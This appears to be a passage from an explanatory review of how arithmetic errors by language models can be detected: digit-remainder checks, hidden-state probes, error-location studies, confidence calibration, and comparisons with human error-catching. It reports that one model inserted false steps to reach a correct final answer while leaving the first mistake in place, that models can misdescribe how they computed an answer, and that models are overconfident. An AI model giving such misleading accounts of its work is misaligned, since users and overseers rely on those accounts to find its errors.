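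A pure misalignment error also passes the check. Shifting a number one place to the left multiplies it by 10, which leaves its remainder on division by 9 unchanged. Readers can notice the extra digit in a short sum, but few would count the digits of a 60-digit answer. Bie and colleagues note that models tend to make further errors as they write, so many misaligned answers are probably not pure shifts. If the model cut 49,645 to the expected four digits and wrote 4,964, the remainder would change from 1 to 5 and the answer would fail the check.

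Remainders of 11 catch most of the shifts that remainders of 9 miss. Shifting a number by one or three places turns its remainder r into 11 − r, because 10 is one less than 11. The correct answer, 7,003, leaves a remainder of 7, while 49,645 leaves 2. This check misses shifts by two places and shifts of a number that is a multiple of 11. Someone with a calculator can redo the sum instead.

### Reading errors from the hidden state

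A program that reads the network's hidden state may find errors that a reader of the answer would miss. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested this in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, using Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that writes one digit per token. They gave the model sums of two three-digit numbers and looked at the hundreds digit of the answer, where the model made most of its errors.

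Researchers trained one probe to read the digit the model was about to write and another to read the correct digit. In the last layers, both were right more than 90% of the time, even though the model got half of the sums wrong. A simple probe that read each digit as an angle on a circle did as well as larger ones, which fits the clock faces that Kantamneni and Tegmark described. If the readings of the two digits differ, the answer is probably wrong. The researchers tested detectors based on this idea and one trained directly to tell right answers from wrong ones. Most judged more than 90% of new sums correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

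The researchers tested whether the probes were doing the addition themselves by training probes on layer 5 of 26. Probes there could read the digits of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but no probe could read the correct answer well until much later layers, so reading the two numbers was not enough to get the answer. The researchers think the probes refine partial, noisy information about the answer that the network has already computed. Wen and colleagues' consistency check, which repaired some wrong digits from probe readings, also depends on such information.

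The detectors also worked on sums inside word problems. Without further training, they classified about 85% of the steps correctly when the model solved addition problems from GSM8K and wrote each step as an equation. One detector flagged 200 steps, of which 178 were wrong. When the researchers told the model that a flagged step looked suspicious and had it calculate that step again, it corrected 11.8% of the wrong steps, about 21 of 178, and left all 22 correct ones unchanged. A more forceful message corrected fewer errors and made one correct step wrong. Warnings therefore help this model only a little, and it would be better to recalculate flagged steps with a calculator.

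False alarms would be a bigger problem in normal use, where errors are rarer than in these tests. If 2% of steps were wrong and a detector judged 90% of right steps and 90% of wrong steps correctly, then in 1,000 steps it would flag 18 of the 20 wrong ones but also 98 correct ones. More than four in five flags would be false. The evidence also comes mainly from one small model, and from addition and subtraction.

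### Finding the first wrong step

Most users can only ask a model to check written work. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, gave six models worked solutions that contained a mistake and asked for the first wrong step. They used 1,002 solutions to school word problems and 2,077 to more advanced problems. In some trials, the model also saw a correct solution. The table shows how often three of the models found the right step:

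| Model | School problems | With a correct solution | Advanced problems | With a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 63.6% | 39.3% | 43.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9% | 62.4% | 24.1% | 39.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% | 30.4% | 21.9% | 28.5% |
| Random choice | 18.3% | | 9.5% | |

Being able to solve a problem helped little in finding the mistake. Llama 3.1 405B solves 96.8% of the problems in GSM8K, the source of the school problems here, but it found the wrong step only about half the time. Across the models, solving a problem and locating the error in it were weakly correlated (below 0.2).

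A correct solution may be hard to compare with a flawed one that uses a different method, so the researchers had each model first rewrite the correct solution to follow the flawed one as closely as possible. This helped most models, but the best scores were still only 64.8% on the school problems and 51.1% on the advanced ones.

Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained specifically to solve mathematics problems, fell to 19.1% on the school problems when given this help. It often left the first mistake in place and added false steps that led to the correct final answer. The errors in these rewritten solutions are plausible because a reader who checked only the last line would find nothing wrong.

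All six models date from 2024 and none writes long hidden reasoning, so newer models may do much better. Asking a model how it reached a direct answer is a poor way to check that answer, because the model can misdescribe its method, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did for 36 + 59.

### How sure is the model?

Users can also ask a model how confident it is. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on trivia, reading, logic and life expectancy. On average, the models reported 88% confidence in their answers and got 79% right.

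The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists had found in people by the 1970s. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they reported 34.2% confidence on average, but the true chance of being right was 9.6%. On the life expectancy questions, the five reasoning models were much better calibrated than the other six.

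Michael and colleagues found that higher confidence went with higher accuracy, but *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were generally about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The models also rated an answer higher when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion weights report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or not.

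A model's stated confidence may reflect its commitment to an answer more than the chance that the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question, stated their confidence, and later decided whether to show the answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Their stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

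The probability that a model gave its chosen answer was a better guide to whether the answer was right than the confidence level it picked from a list. Kumaran calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probabilities scored 0.62 to 0.80, and the confidence levels scored 0.53 to 0.65. The figures come from four models that answered multiple-choice questions without long working. In reasoning models too, the later decision depended more on stated confidence than on correctness.

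None of these studies tested arithmetic separately, but *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudever, 2026) did. Ten small open models predicted their accuracy on multiple-choice questions, then answered them without writing out any working. Two of the five question sets consisted of calculations. On average across all five, the predictions had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04).

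The researchers then trained the models, with an added probe, to predict their own accuracy, which raised the average correlation to 0.73 on new topics. For Qwen3.5-9B on one of the arithmetic sets, it reached 0.99. But the new calculations were close in kind and difficulty to those in the training set. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy on science or medicine, they mainly tracked how consistent their answers were:

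consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options, and H is the entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over them. Consistency is 1 if the model puts all its probability on one option, whether that option is right or wrong, and 0 if it spreads the probability evenly.

This suggests that a model could flag carry errors more easily than regularly dropped minus signs. Wen and colleagues found that hidden states behind carry errors lie close to the boundary between two neighbouring digits. The model probably splits its probability between those digits, so its consistency would be low. A model that regularly leaves out a minus sign would be consistent and still wrong. This is an inference, since neither study measured consistency at carries.

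### How people catch errors

People are good at noticing that they did something they didn't intend, but much worse at noticing that their intention was wrong. *Strategy Changes After Errors Improve Performance* describes a study in which people making coffee still made many errors after practice but detected most of them. According to rough figures for spreadsheets in *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008), people find 85% to 99% of slips such as typing errors, 40% to 60% of wrong formulas, and almost none of the errors in overall design.

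Panko also describes a 1984 study in which Allwood watched students solve mathematical problems. The students corrected many of their errors. Sometimes they suspected a particular mistake, and sometimes they only felt that something was off. They also routinely rechecked parts of their work without suspecting a mistake, and often found errors this way that they had otherwise missed.

In quick tasks with hundreds of trials, people tend to take longer on the trial after a mistake, even when they say nothing about it. Psychologists have studied this post-error slowing since the 1960s (*How to measure post-error slowing*), and *Examining the effect of perceived performance-contingent gains, losses and errors on arithmetic* describes it as a robust effect.

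Slowing down after an error does not always help people. Some studies found that accuracy improved after an error, others found no change, and others found that it fell. People may slow down to be more careful, or because the error distracted them. A model that answers directly has no equivalent slowdown, because it uses the same number of layers for each token whatever came before.

Finding someone else's errors is harder. Proofreaders catch about 85% to 95% of misspellings that are not words, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that form another word, such as "love" for "live". A wrong digit in a sum is always like the second kind of misspelling, because every string of digits is a number.

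*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) combines nine experiments in which more than 1,000 people searched spreadsheets for errors and found 60% of them on average. In one experiment, no experienced developer found all 14 errors, and fewer than 10% of the participants found each of the three hardest. In another, experience with spreadsheets made people faster but no better at finding errors.

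These people also tended to be too sure of their work. Panko illustrates this with a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of people quickly answer that the ball costs ten cents, and they feel as sure of this as they would of a simple subtraction. The right answer is five cents, but ten cents is plausible because it and a dollar add up to $1.10.

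Panko's figures suggest that people are less likely to catch an error in a sum when a model does it for them. Someone who adds the numbers by hand will notice many of their own slips along the way, but someone who reads a model's answer is checking work they did not do. No study described here has measured how many of a model's wrong sums people catch.

### Do AI mistakes cluster?

Readers know where to look for mistakes that follow a pattern. Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* that people's mistakes follow patterns and language models' mistakes do not. People err at the edges of what they know, so someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and will often admit to not knowing. They also make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted. Institutions have built their safeguards around these patterns.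 Casinos, for example, rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long.

According to Schneier and Sanders, a language model's errors seem to come at random times and don't cluster around particular topics, and the model states them as confidently as its correct answers. They write that a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats.

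Models' arithmetic errors follow clear patterns. In the tests by Bie and colleagues, models got longer sums wrong more often, and most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, so a person checking its answers could start with the columns that add up to 9 or 10. The noise formula in *A model of errors in transformers* also relates accuracy to length in most of the tasks tested.

That formula implies something like fatigue. With the values that roughly fit Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 on addition, accuracy is the same as if the model failed at 0.9% of digits in a 10-digit sum and 4.7% in a 40-digit sum. The rate would rise with the length of the task rather than the time spent working, so a rest would not help.

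But a teacher would not expect these patterns. GPT-3.5's errors were mostly in the same digit position of the answer, regardless of how many carries the sum had. Singh and Strouse took this regularity as a sign that the model was using some underlying algorithm rather than loosely matching similar sums. Such errors would seem random to a person who judges difficulty by human standards, which is partly what Schneier and Sanders describe.

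When a long sum has several close carries, which one goes wrong first is also often nearly random.

The arithmetic results cover only one topic, so they cannot settle the wider claim about how errors spread over many. In Mohsenvand's October 2026 test, the newest models made errors only in sums of 300 digits or more, which looks much like a limit on the length of sum they can do reliably. These errors may look like the weirdness that Schneier and Sanders describe, since AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, but a mathematician adding numbers that long by hand might well slip too.

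The evidence on confidence fits Schneier and Sanders's view better, at least for the confidence that models state. A model's probabilities and hidden states contain more information about its errors than its stated confidence does, but most users never see them. People are also a poor standard for comparison, since those who wrongly answer ten cents to the bat-and-ball problem are quite sure of it.

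Schneier and Sanders also note that models' errors resemble human ones in some ways. Rewording a question can change a model's answer, just as it changes how people respond to opinion polls. They suggest using this sensitivity to catch mistakes by asking a model the same question several times in slightly different ways, repetition that would annoy a person.

If each attempt at a sum failed independently 10% of the time, at least two out of three attempts would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. Rewording should therefore help most with errors near a carry threshold, where a small change can make the answer right or wrong. It would do little to fix a missing minus sign, an error that persisted when Jobanputra and colleagues rewrote 3 − 7 as −7 + 3.
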